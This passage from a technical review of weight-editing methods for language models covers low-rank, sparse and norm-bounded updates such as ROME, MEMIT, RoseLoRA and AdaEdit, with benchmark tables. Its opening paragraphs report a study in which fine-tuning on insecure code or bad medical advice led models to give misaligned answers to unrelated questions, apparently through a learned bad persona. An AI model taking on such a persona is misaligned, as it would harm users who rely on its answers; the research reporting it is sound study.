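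A low rank may even broaden an update's effect. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. When they used low-rank adapters, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights on the same data. They argue that adopting a generally bad persona is an easy way to reduce the training loss, and that a model with more freedom to change can learn the specific task without it.

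However, the pattern depends on the data. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on bad medical advice, about 24% of answers were misaligned. The insecure-code comparison also used different learning rates for the two methods, and some of their results come from a single training run. These experiments show that a low rank does not guarantee a narrow effect, but they all taught a behaviour through thousands of examples, so they do not show that a rank-one edit of Gazi University's headquarters would spread in the same way.

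### Can an edit be exact and perfectly local?

Guo argues that no choice of rank can make an edit both exact and perfectly local if the model stores more features than it has dimensions, a condition known as superposition. Suppose a layer stores n features under keys w₁ to wₙ, each with d entries, and n is larger than d. To change feature i alone, the update must satisfy

ΔWwᵢ = r and ΔWwⱼ = 0 for every other j.

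Each row of ΔW has d entries. Meeting the condition for feature i leaves only d − 1 degrees of freedom for the other n − 1 conditions. More directly, if the other keys span the whole space, wᵢ is a combination of them, so an update of any rank that maps them all to zero must also map wᵢ to zero.

Guo also puts a number on the unavoidable disturbance. For an exact edit, its average over the other features is at least

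(c/√d) ‖r‖ (1 − d/n),

where c describes how much the keys overlap. For Llama-2 7B, Guo uses d = 4,096, c = 1.10 and n/d = 2.1, which gives about 0.9% of ‖r‖. A disturbance of that size may not change a single answer.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The layer stores features linearly, as W does with keys and values. Guo acknowledges that real representations involve nonlinear interactions.
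- The keys are nearly at right angles. Guo's formal assumption only caps their overlap, which is not enough for a lower bound, because a key exactly at right angles to all the others would meet the cap and allow an edit without any disturbance. The proof gets its bound by also treating the overlaps as random.
- Every other feature counts equally. ROME weights directions by how much ordinary text uses them, so it can move the disturbance to where it matters less.

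The impossibility argument is convincing under these conditions, but the edit budget that Guo derives from it is much less convincing. According to the theory, spreading edits over three layers should triple the budget from about 13 edits to 38. In Guo's test of MEMIT on three layers, retention of trivia facts had already fallen to 90.4% after 15 edits and 83.7% after 25. Guo also reports that the budget rose from 13 edits at rank one to 34 at rank three and 89 at rank ten. This gain may be useful in practice, but the impossibility argument does not predict it, because the argument already allows updates of any rank.

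MEMIT made 10,000 zsRE edits with almost no loss, which is also hard to reconcile with a budget in the tens. Part of the difference may come from the tests. MEMIT inserted those facts as one batch, and Meng and colleagues had themselves warned that zsRE's unrelated questions detect damage poorly. The trade-off is clear on the harder CounterFact test, where *KLOD*'s locality after 3,000 edits was only 44.75% on Llama3-8B-Instruct and 29.45% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even though it fine-tunes the model with KL terms meant to protect its other predictions.

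### Cutting the rank of a finished update

An editor can also train without a rank limit and reduce the rank afterwards. Singular value decomposition splits any update into rank-one pieces, and the editor keeps those with the largest singular values. The difficult part is choosing how many to keep.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions. When rank was measured by counting the singular values above 1% of the largest, the average update had 97% of full rank, close to the 99.6% of a random matrix. The stable rank of the same updates, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, was 4.5 times lower than that of random matrices. Both results are correct, because the updates have a few strong directions and many weak ones. Someone editing a model's weights will therefore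 get a very different rank cutoff depending on which measure they use.

Altaf then tested whether the cutoff matters, starting with Timber, an edit Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025. Timber keeps the strongest directions of a post-training update and shrinks the rest. An entropy-based measure called effective rank sets how many directions it keeps. In Qwen3-0.6B, this cutoff leaves 98.9% of the update's squared norm untouched. Altaf compared Timber with a much lower cutoff based on stable rank, and with multiplying the whole update by about 0.75, which gives the same total size as the stable-rank edit. The table shows changes in percentage points on 1,319 GSM8K math problems, with 95% intervals. Before these edits, the model solved 62.3% of the problems in one attempt and 85.1% in at least one of eight.

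| Edit | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Timber, weak directions × 0.2 | 0.0 (−0.8 to 0.8) | +0.2 (−1.4 to 1.8) |
| Timber, weak directions × 0.5 | +0.7 (0.0 to 1.6) | +0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| Stable-rank cutoff, weak directions × 0.5 | +0.6 (−0.5 to 1.7) | +1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) |
| Whole update × 0.75 | +3.4 (2.4 to 4.5) | +2.7 (1.1 to 4.2) |

Shrinking all directions uniformly thus did at least as well as choosing among them by singular value. But it did not help on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Uniform shrinking changed mean accuracy there by −3.1 points (−7.1 to 0.9), and a stable-rank cutoff with a factor of 0.2 changed it by −4.6 points (−9.3 to 0.2).

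The study tested one small model, on reasoning tasks rather than facts. The update was the model's entire post-training, spread over all its attention and feed-forward matrices. A spectral cutoff may therefore still help with a factual edit, but the results give an editor good reason to try plain shrinking as a comparison.

Another of Altaf's experiments shows that an update's rank and size do not guarantee that it preserves a model's abilities. Altaf took the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which solved 59.5% of the GSM8K problems, and added an update with the same singular values as the real post-training update but random directions. The two updates therefore had the same rank, spectral norm and Frobenius norm. The model with the real update, which is the instruct model, solved 64.5% with its own prompt format, while the model with the random-direction update solved 5.8%.

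## Choosing which weights may change

A low-rank update usually changes every weight in the matrix, but an editor can also force most entries of ΔW to be exactly zero to limit which keys the edit affects. If ΔW is the column r times a row a, it adds r(a·k) to the layer's output for the key k. Entries of k where a is zero don't contribute to a·k, so the edit does not affect text whose keys are zero wherever a is nonzero.

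In this example with three-entry keys, both updates produce the full change r for the edited fact. The norms are calculated for an r of length 1.

| Key | Row (0.5, 0.5, 0), norm 0.71 | Row (1, 0, 0), norm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), the edited fact | 100% of r | 100% of r |
| (0, 1, 1) | 50% of r | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 50% of r | 100% of r |

The sparser edit leaves one unrelated fact intact but disturbs the other twice as much, so it helps only if the editor picks the right entries to change.

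The sparser edit is also larger. If all entries of a key have the same size and the edit may use only 5% of them, the smallest possible update has a Frobenius norm √20, or about 4.5, times as large as when the edit may use them all. Its largest entry is 20 times as large. The increase is smaller when a few entries make up most of the key's length, but a sparsity limit and a norm bound can still together rule out an edit that either alone would allow.

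### Why sparse factors can have a dense product

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RoseLoRA*, added a sparsity limit to LoRA. Ideally, training would minimise the loss on the new facts while keeping the share of nonzero entries in the product BA below some value τ. Finding the best set of entries is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Even if an editor knew which entries should be zero, keeping them at zero would be hard, because training adjusts A and B rather than their product.

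Pruning A and B separately does not guarantee that their product BA is sparse. For example, if B has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and A has the rows (3, 4) and (0, 0), half the entries of each matrix are zero, but BA has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), with no zeros. Wang and colleagues give the general case, in which A has one full row, B has one full column and everything else is zero. At rank 32, both factors are about 97% zeros, but BA can still change every weight.

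To fix this, they limit the number of nonzero entries in each row of A and each column of B, instead of in each whole matrix. This guarantees a minimum sparsity for the product. From here on, r is the rank, as in LoRA, and s is the fraction of zeros in each row of A and each column of B.

1. BA is the sum of r pieces, each a column of B times the matching row of A.
2. An entry of one piece is nonzero only if the entries it comes from, one in the column and one in the row, are both nonzero. The nonzero share of each piece is therefore (1 − s)².
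3. In the worst case, the nonzero entries of different pieces never coincide, so their shares add up to r(1 − s)².

The share of weights that the update leaves unchanged is therefore at least

1 − r(1 − s)².

If the sparsity differs between rows and columns, the same proof works with the sum of the separate products in place of r(1 − s)².

For fact editing, Wang and colleagues used rank 4 and s = 0.95, which leaves at least 99% of the entries unchanged. For commonsense and arithmetic training, they used rank 32 and s = 0.865, which guarantees that at least about 42% stay unchanged. Guaranteeing 99% at rank 32 would require s of about 0.982.

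The true sparsity depends on how much the pieces overlap. *LoRASculpt* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if the nonzero positions are random, the expected share of zeros in BA is (1 − (1 − s)²)^r. Overlap is greatest when all columns of B have their nonzero entries in the same positions and all rows of A do too. *The Quest for Winning Tickets in Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) achieves this by zeroing whole rows of B and whole columns of A. The sparsity of the product then no longer depends on the rank, but every piece must use the same inputs and outputs.

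| Share of zeros in BA | Worst case | Random positions | Shared positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 4, s = 0.95 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Rank 32, s = 0.865 | 41.7% | 55.5% | 98.2% |

The number of trained parameters can therefore understate how many weights an edit can change. In the commonsense run, the surviving entries of A and B made up about 0.03% of the model's parameters, but their product could change up to 58% of the weights in each matrix they were applied to.

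### How RoseLoRA selects the entries

RoseLoRA decides during training which entries of A and B to keep. Each step has four parts:

1. **Update.** Gradient descent changes A and B as usual.
2. **Score.** Each entry gets the score |entry × gradient|, which estimates how much the loss would change if that entry were zero. An entry of 0.2 with a gradient of 0.05 scores 0.01, and so does an entry of 0.01 with a gradient of 1.
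3. **Smooth.** Scores from a small batch of examples are noisy, so the method keeps a running average: new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current score. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.8, so the current score counts for 20%.
4. **Prune.** In each row of A and each column of B, the entries with the highest averages stay and the rest become zero.

The share to keep starts at 100% and falls gradually to its final value τ = 1 − s. If pruning begins at step t₁ and reaches its target at step t₂, the share kept at a step t in between is

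τ(t) = τ + (1 − τ) (1 − (t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁))³.

With τ = 0.05, the share of entries kept falls to 45% after a quarter of the pruning period, 17% after half and 6% after three quarters. Most of the pruning therefore happens early, then slows as the last few entries are removed. The unpruned steps before t₁ are also useful because B starts at zero, so every score is zero at first and cannot yet be used to rank the entries.

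A pruned entry seldom returns, so early mistakes are hard to undo. An entry's score is zero while the entry is zero, so the running average of that score shrinks at every step. The score also covers only the training examples, which means it can identify entries that the new fact needs but not entries that would damage other facts. For fact editing, Wang and colleagues clip both factors to a norm bound as well, after each pruning step.

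### Does sparse LoRA forget less?

Wang and colleagues used TriviaQA and MMLU to compare how well RoseLoRA and plain LoRA preserve knowledge from before fine-tuning. This experiment had no norm bound. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the first two training sets below, which teach commonsense and arithmetic reasoning, and LLaMA-2 7B on the third, Ultrafeedback, which teaches a model to follow instructions.

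| Training data | Test | Before | After LoRA | After RoseLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | TriviaQA | 48.6 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Commonsense | MMLU | 29.8 | 23.1 | 38.1 |
| Arithmetic | TriviaQA | 48.6 | 30.5 | 51.3 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU | 29.8 | 32.7 | 39.0 |
| Ultrafeedback | TriviaQA | 52.5 | 23.5 | 30.1 |
| Ultrafeedback | MMLU | 41.2 | 43.0 | 44.9 |

The sparse version did better in every row, and the difference on TriviaQA after commonsense training was very large. But the test measures more than forgetting, because every MMLU score after RoseLoRA was higher than before training. LLaMA 7B first scored 29.8% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so training may have improved its ability to answer multiple-choice questions. On TriviaQA, training may instead lower the score by making the model use a rigid answer format, even for facts it retains.

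The experiment does not isolate sparsity either. In the commonsense and arithmetic runs, the guarantee covered only 42% of the weights in each adapted matrix. RoseLoRA also trained fewer parameters, and the comparison did not match the two updates in size, so a smaller norm may explain some of the difference. The adapters were in the attention blocks, so the results provide little evidence about W.

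The Ultrafeedback run suggests that sparsity alone may not protect unrelated knowledge. Wang and colleagues list s = 0.85 for this run, but they also report training 0.0037% of the parameters, which fits s = 0.985. If s was 0.985, the update left at least 99% of the entries in each adapted matrix unchanged, and the model still lost 22 points on TriviaQA.

### Pruning a finished update

An editor can also compute a dense update and then prune it. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule called RECT, which divides the size of each change by the size of the original weight, keeps the entries with the largest ratios and sets the rest to zero. A change of 0.02 to a weight of 0.01 therefore ranks above a change of 0.1 to a weight of 1. RECT can discard the largest absolute changes, but it reduces the update's norm less than keeping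 the same number of the smallest absolute changes would.

On GPT-2 XL, Gu and colleagues found that zeroing more entries of the update better preserved general abilities such as summarisation and question answering, but keeping only the top 20% could damage the edit. RECT does not adjust the entries it keeps, so the pruned update no longer gives exactly the intended output for the edited key.

Li and Chu (2025), in *AdaEdit*, were more optimistic about keeping the same share, 20% of each update's entries. In their tests of 500 MEMIT edits on Llama-2 7B and on GPT-J, overall editing performance did not suffer, whether they kept the largest entries or a random selection. They concluded that at least 80% of the entries are redundant. The success of random selection suggests that the information is spread over many entries, not that the important ones are easy to identify. In sequential editing,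 both selection rules slowed the decline in performance only slightly.

They therefore developed a rule that uses the low rank of the update as well:

1. Take the singular value decomposition of the update and keep the strongest rank-one pieces.
2. In each singular vector, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Rescale each vector to its original length. If only the larger entry of (0.8, 0.6) survives, the vector becomes (1, 0).
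4. Multiply the vectors back together.

The resulting pieces have the same form as RoseLoRA's, so the bound 1 − r(1 − s)² applies too. But RoseLoRA continues training while it prunes, so the surviving entries can adapt, whereas this procedure only rescales them. The rescaling restores each piece's original norm, so the benefit cannot come from making the pieces smaller.

The complete method, AdaEdit, also computes the target output differently, using only the state of the feed-forward block. The table compares AdaEdit with AlphaEdit on Llama-3 8B. The edits were made one at a time, with 3,000 for the CounterFact scores and 5,000 for the general tests.

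| Test | Before edits | AlphaEdit | AdaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact edit success | 10.3 | 97.2 | 97.3 |
| CounterFact generalisation | 11.5 | 90.9 | 91.2 |
| CounterFact locality | 88.7 | 68.5 | 68.2 |
| MMLU | 69.3 | 65.2 | 66.2 |
| GSM8K | 57.4 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| TriviaQA | 76.3 | 72.3 | 71.6 |

AdaEdit did far better than MEMIT, whose edit success was 27.5%. But AlphaEdit got almost the same results as AdaEdit without sparsifying its updates, so this level of performance does not require sparse updates.

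Separate evidence suggests that a few directions matter most. In *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for mathematical questions on two 3-billion-parameter models. They then continued training with only some of each adapter's learned output directions. Keeping two or four directions per matrix worked best in all twelve cases. This supports dropping the weaker singular vectors, but not zeroing entries within the ones that remain.

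### Choosing a sparse target

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, intervene earlier, when the editor searches for the target output v*. Let r again be the change in output, v* − Wk*. MEMIT's search already penalizes the squared length of r, and the paper adds a lasso penalty, λ₁ times the sum of the absolute values of r's entries. The squared penalty hardly affects entries that are already small, but the lasso pushes on every entry with the same strength, so it drives those that contribute little towards zero. Where an entry of r is zero, a single edit leaves the corresponding row of W unchanged.

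These zeros don't automatically make a single edit less disruptive. The disturbance to another key has length ‖r‖ |a·k|, which depends on the length of r but not on how many of its entries are zero. The zeros help when edits accumulate, because vectors with few nonzero entries are less likely to overlap and so tend to be closer to right angles. If a hundred edits each disturb a key by one unit, the total disturbance is 100 units when they all point in the same direction, but only 10 when they are all at right angles to each other.

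Chen and colleagues tested this on 2,000 CounterFact edits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With the lasso, the average absolute dot product between the changes for two facts fell from 541 to 251, while the loss on the new answers rose only from 0.0152 to 0.0161. The penalty mainly shrank small entries and left the largest ones almost unchanged.

They also varied the strength of the penalty, inserting all 2,000 edits as one batch. Success and generalisation here count only answers that the model generates exactly right. The last two columns compare predictions on unrelated prompts before and after the edits.

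| Model | λ₁ | Edit success | Generalisation | KL divergence | Same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0 (MEMIT) | 75.0% | 43.3% | 0.85 | 62.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.0003 | 95.8% | 60.0% | 0.97 | 63.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.0009 | 87.6% | 46.3% | 0.76 | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 (MEMIT) | 92.3% | 70.4% | 2.23 | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0003 | 99.9% | 71.7% | 0.65 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0009 | 98.3% | 62.0% | 0.47 | 82.8% |

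A moderate penalty improved the edits and, on Qwen, greatly reduced the side effects. A stronger penalty protected other predictions further but reduced generalisation. The gains were not universal, as exact edit success on GPT-J and zsRE fell from 96.6% to 89.1%. After 10,000 edits on Qwen, success was 59.0%, compared with 5.7% for MEMIT, but the model kept its top prediction on only 19.7% of unrelated prompts.

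Sparse targets also work with other ways of computing the update. On Qwen, adding them to RECT raised the share of unchanged top predictions from 41.6% to 68.9%, and adding them to AlphaEdit raised it from 38.2% to 71.1%. RECT alone had scored almost the same as MEMIT in this test, so in this batch setting, choosing a better target helped much more than pruning the finished update.

The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Chen and colleagues point out that training produces small values rather than exact zeros, and that two sparse vectors can still use the same entries. They attribute the gains to which entries are selected rather than to smaller changes overall. Comparing the method with a squared penalty made strong enough to give r the same length would test this more directly.

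In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) also select entries of the target v*. After half of the usual optimisation steps, they score each entry by multiplying it by its gradient, and keep those whose score exceeds a threshold in absolute value. The remaining steps retrain only these entries, with a lasso penalty that is lighter on high-scoring entries and a squared penalty on all of them. In their tests on GPT-2 XL with zsRE, selecting entries by this score worked better than selecting them by gradient alone, by size alone or at random.

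Their stated aim is to leave the other dimensions unmodified, and a row of W stays unchanged when the corresponding entry of r is zero. But their formula sets the other entries of v* to zero instead, so the edit has to cancel whatever the layer previously produced in those dimensions.

Xu and colleagues report that the method preserved over 70% of general abilities during sequential editing on GPT-2 XL and Llama-3 8B, though performance still declined as edits accumulated. They used 50 single edits to choose thresholds that would keep the edits effective. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, edit success still fell from 100% to 98% for ROME and from 90% to 80% for MEMIT, and generalisation fell by four points for both.

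### Selecting weights that other tasks need least

All the methods so far choose entries based on the edit. In *LoKI*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2026) start instead from the knowledge to be protected. They estimate how much each row of W contributes to the model's answers on MMLU questions by adding up gradients while scaling the row's output from zero to its normal value. They then train only the rows that most often rank lowest, choosing the same number in each layer.

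They used this method to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to call software functions, and measured the average relative loss on six general benchmarks, which did not include MMLU. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, trains the direction and size of the weights separately.

| Method | Weights trained | Function-calling accuracy | Loss on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 42 million | 58.3% | 16.1% |
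| DoRA, rank 16 | 43 million | 58.9% | 4.9% |
| LoKI, 10% of rows | 188 million | 56.8% | 0.3% |
| LoKI, 30% of rows | 563 million | 58.9% | 1.2% |

LoKI trained up to 13 times as many parameters as LoRA and did much less damage, so a small number of trained parameters is a poor indicator of safety.

The selection score does help identify rows that matter for general abilities. Zeroing the top 1% of rows reduced benchmark scores by 36.7% on average, compared with 11.4% for the bottom 1%. But the equal quota per layer mattered at least as much. On Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, training 10% of the rows with the quota reduced the scores by 8.9%. Without the quota, training the lowest-scoring rows reduced them by 30.5%, not much less than the 39.0% for the highest-scoring rows. The models in these experiments learned whole tasks from many examples, so the quota may not help with a single-fact edit,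 which often changes only one or a few layers.

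## Setting a norm bound and clipping after pruning

A low-rank, sparse update can still be large. To limit its size, an editor can cap each weight's change, scale down the whole update, penalise its norm during training or set a maximum size relative to the original matrix.

### Four ways to limit the size

In these formulas, ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, δ is a fixed bound, μ is the strength of a penalty, and ε is a fraction of the original matrix's norm.

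| Limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| Cap on each weight | Replace each entry ΔWᵢⱼ by max(−δ, min(δ, ΔWᵢⱼ)) |
| Frobenius bound | Multiply ΔW by min(1, δ/‖ΔW‖) |
| Soft penalty | Minimise the training loss + μ‖ΔW‖² |
| Relative budget | Multiply ΔW by min(1, ε‖W‖/‖ΔW‖) |

Zhu and colleagues tried both the cap and the Frobenius bound. After every gradient step, they moved the weights to the nearest point that satisfied the chosen limit. The formulas in the table give these points. The cap produced more stable results, and this version appears in later papers as constrained fine-tuning, FT+L or FT-L.

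Capping an update's entries affects it differently from shrinking the whole update. The table shows the effect of each on the rank-one matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), when its entries are capped at 5 or the whole matrix is shrunk to the capped version's norm.

| Update | Rows | Norm | Rank | Change for the key (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4) and (6, 8) | 11.18 | 1 | (0, 0) |
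| Capped | (3, 4) and (5, 5) | 8.66 | 2 | (0, 5) |
| Shrunk | (2.32, 3.10) and (4.65, 6.20) | 8.66 | 1 | (0, 0) |

The capped update is smaller than the original, but it has a higher rank and changes the output for a key that the original does not affect. Shrinking preserves the rank and scales the change for every key by the same factor. A method that chooses the direction of its update carefully, as ROME does, should therefore shrink the update rather than cap it. The problem is less serious in constrained fine-tuning, because the next gradient step can partly correct the distortion.

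A soft penalty has no ceiling. For a single fact with key k* and needed change r, minimising ‖ΔWk* − r‖² + μ‖ΔW‖² gives

ΔW = r k*ᵀ / (‖k*‖² + μ).

If the key has length 2 and μ is 1, the penalized edit makes 80% of the needed change r, whatever its length. When r has length 1, the update's norm is 0.4, and a hard bound of 0.4 gives the same result. When r has length 2, the penalized edit still makes 80% of the change and its norm rises to 0.8, while the hard bound allows only 40%. The penalty therefore lets the norm grow with the size of the needed change, whereas a fixed bound can leave more of a large change unmade.

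*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this by adjusting the penalty for each edit, making it weaker for hard edits and stronger for easy ones. The method outperformed earlier editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-3-8B in runs of up to 10,000 edits. It also gives extra protection to a low-rank subspace of core knowledge, so the gain may not come from the adaptive penalty.

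A penalty still needs tuning. The best strength of weight decay for fine-tuning GPT-J depended heavily on the number of edits. The model fine-tuned on 10,000 CounterFact edits was trained with weight decay and could no longer generate normal text.

### A budget relative to the original matrix

A fixed δ of 1 allows a change of up to 10% of the norm for a matrix of norm 10, but only 0.5% for a matrix of norm 200. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead express the bound as a share of the original norm. They edited Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, which tended to find a criminal charge established even after a decisive fact in the case had changed. The edit was meant to correct these verdicts without weakening guilty verdicts that the facts support.

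PROSE computes its updates by regression with a soft penalty, reduces them to a rank between 64 and 128, and then applies the norm budget ε. It edits two matrices in one layer, the output matrix of the attention block and W, and shrinks both updates by the same factor, which preserves their relative sizes. For example, if the updates have 60% and 20% of the norms of the original matrices and ε is 0.3, the larger ratio is twice the budget, so PROSE halves both updates, to 30% and 10%.

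Wang, Tian and colleagues tried large budgets, from 0.15 to 0.55. PROSE also makes three successive updates, one for each stage of the legal reasoning, each with its own budget, so the total change can be larger than any one budget allows.

Their experiments don't support relying on such a budget alone. The regression includes terms that hold the layer's output steady on supported guilty verdicts and other correct cases. When the researchers removed only these terms, the share of matching guilty verdicts that survived the edit fell from 90.8% to 41.0% on Qwen and from 94.0% to 2.9% on GLM. They did not test a version without the budget, so its separate effect is unknown.

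*EtCon* (2025), a fine-tuning method, limits how much the model's predictions change, rather than how much its weights change. It uses a technique from reinforcement learning, clipping the ratio of the target answer's new probability to its old one. This is closer to the output constraints that De Cao and colleagues recommended than to a norm bound.

### Early evidence from BERT

Zhu and colleagues mainly tested BERT-Base, a model with 110 million weights that fills in masked words. They first fine-tuned it on facts from Wikipedia, which raised its accuracy on those facts from 28.9% to 50.5%. Then they changed some of the facts by training a single transformer block, and measured accuracy on the changed facts and on all the others. For the bounded runs, they report results for the cap that gave the highest average of the two accuracies.

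| Facts changed | Block trained | Cap | Changed facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | last | none | 82.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 | last | yes | 77.8% | 43.4% |
| 512 | last | yes | 69.9% | 14.7% |
| 512 | first | yes | 72.9% | 21.1% |

When 32 facts were changed, the norm bound preserved 86% of the model's accuracy on the other facts and lowered accuracy on the changed ones by less than five points. Without the bound, training just one of the twelve blocks erased almost all the other facts, so restricting an edit to one layer is no substitute for limiting its size.

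With 512 facts, the cap no longer protected unrelated knowledge well, partly because editing more facts requires a larger norm. If the keys of n facts are orthogonal and each fact needs an update of the same norm, the combined update has √n times that norm. Going from 32 to 512 facts multiplies it by four. A bound that is right for 32 facts may therefore be too tight to store 512, while a looser bound allows more damage.

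Zhu and colleagues attributed the decline to the limited capacity of one block. They tried to prevent it by including as many examples of unchanged facts as changed ones in every training batch. This made hardly any difference in the last block, where accuracy was 70.6% on the changed facts and 15.3% on the unchanged ones. In the middle block, it raised accuracy on the changed facts from 71.1% to 76.0% but lowered accuracy on the unchanged ones from 16.2% to 8.7%. Training went through the changed facts ten times but covered only about a tenth of the examples of unchanged facts, so it still favoured the changes.

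### Bounded fine-tuning against ROME

Meng and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger models that generate text. In the table, FT fine-tunes one feed-forward matrix without a bound, and FT+L adds a cap on the change to each weight. The scores are from CounterFact.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
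| GPT-2 XL | FT | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | FT+L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | FT | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | FT+L | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

On GPT-J, FT+L kept locality as high as ROME did. It also prevented the repetitive text that unbounded fine-tuning caused. Generation entropy was 622 before the edit, 623 after FT+L and 388 after unbounded fine-tuning. But with FT+L, the new answer appeared for fewer than half of the rewordings.

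One of the test edits changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After FT+L, the model wrote that Curie worked with other scientists to develop vaccines, but it still wrote about the discovery of radium when the prompt began "My favorite scientist is". Fifteen volunteers compared texts after 50 such edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to pick ROME's text over FT+L's as the reverse when judging consistency with the new fact, but they found FT+L's text somewhat more fluent.

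Meng and colleagues chose the best layer for each method separately. On GPT-J, FT changed layer 21 and FT+L changed layer 0, so some of the difference in locality and generalisation in the table may come from the layer rather than the bound.

However, the weak generalisation has appeared elsewhere. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares constrained fine-tuning with an adapted MEMIT on LLaDA, a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. When the two methods preserved other facts about equally well, the MEMIT-style edits carried over to rewordings much better. A norm bound can keep an edit from affecting other facts, but it does not train the model to apply the new fact to other wordings.

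The name FT-L does not always refer to a method with a norm bound, so results reported under it need some care. Wang and colleagues, who developed RoseLoRA, describe their FT-L baseline only as fine-tuning of the layer that ROME identifies. *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a method with this name scored 0.57 on edit success and 0.96 on locality after one edit to LLaMA 2 7B. After ten edits, locality was 0.12. Without knowing the bound, if there was one, we cannot tell whether it was too tight for the first edit or too loose by the tenth.

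### Why RoseLoRA prunes before it clips

For fact editing, RoseLoRA combines the limits on rank and sparsity with a norm bound. The bound applies to the two thin matrices, not to their product:

‖A‖² ≤ α and ‖B‖² ≤ α, with α = 0.003.

This α is unrelated to the scaling constant of the same name in LoRA. Each training step now has three parts:

1. Gradient descent changes A and B.
2. Pruning sets the lowest-scoring entries to zero, eventually leaving 5% of each row of A and each column of B.
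3. Clipping brings A and B back inside their bounds. If this means shrinking, A becomes A · min(1, √α/‖A‖), and B changes in the same way.

After the third part, the edit satisfies both limits. Shrinking it leaves zeros at zero, so it stays as sparse as the second part made it. Clipping before pruning would also satisfy both limits, because setting entries to zero never increases the Frobenius norm, but it would leave the edit smaller than the norm bound allows.

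Suppose all entries of A have the same size and its norm is ten times the bound. If the editor prunes first and keeps 5% of the entries, the norm falls to √0.05, or 22%, of its old value. This is still 2.2 times the bound, so clipping then reduces it to the bound. If the editor clips first, the norm falls to the bound, and pruning then reduces it to 22% of the bound. The same entries survive in both cases, but clipping first leaves them less than a quarter as large as pruning first does. If the same happens to B, the product BA has 5% of the norm it would have had if both matrices had been pruned first.

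The difference disappears when the matrices are already well inside their bounds, because clipping then does nothing. This is unlikely at the start of training. LoRA software commonly draws the entries of A uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of columns. With rank 4, the squared norm of A then starts near 1.33, more than 400 times the limit, so the first clipping step would shrink A by a factor of about 21.

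Clipping the update at every training step lets later gradient steps redirect the remaining norm to the entries that help most with the new fact. Shrinking the update only once, after training, weakens the edit, and no later steps can make up for the loss.

### How much one matrix can change

Each feed-forward matrix in LLaMA 7B has 11,008 × 4,096 entries, or about 45 million. At rank 4 and a sparsity of 0.95, pruning leaves about 205 entries in each row of A and 550 in each column of B, for a total of just over 3,000 trained numbers. The four rank-one pieces built from these numbers can change at most about 451,000 entries of the full matrix, which is the 1% that the sparsity bound allows.

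The bound on the product follows from the bounds on A and B, because the Frobenius norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms:

‖BA‖ ≤ ‖B‖ ‖A‖ ≤ √α · √α = α = 0.003.

The update reaches this ceiling only if its pieces all point the same way, which makes it a rank-one matrix. If the four pieces are equally strong and their rows and columns are at right angles to each other, the norm is at most 0.0015, so spreading the update over more directions at a fixed α makes it smaller. The calculation assumes that the update is BA, as in Wang and colleagues' formula. If an implementation also applies LoRA's scaling factor, the ceiling scales by that factor.

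If we assume, for illustration, that the original weights have a typical size of 0.02, the norm of W would be about 134, and the update could be at most 0.002% of that. Even the tightest budget in PROSE's range, 15%, would allow an update with a norm of 20. The cap that Meng and colleagues chose for GPT-J, 0.00005 per weight, allows a norm of up to 0.41, reached when every entry of its 4,096 × 16,384 matrix changes by the full amount.

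RoseLoRA edits three feed-forward matrices per layer. If all 32 layers of the model receive adapters, the combined norm of the 96 updates can reach √96 × 0.003, or about 0.03. That is still very small for a method with near-perfect reported edit success.

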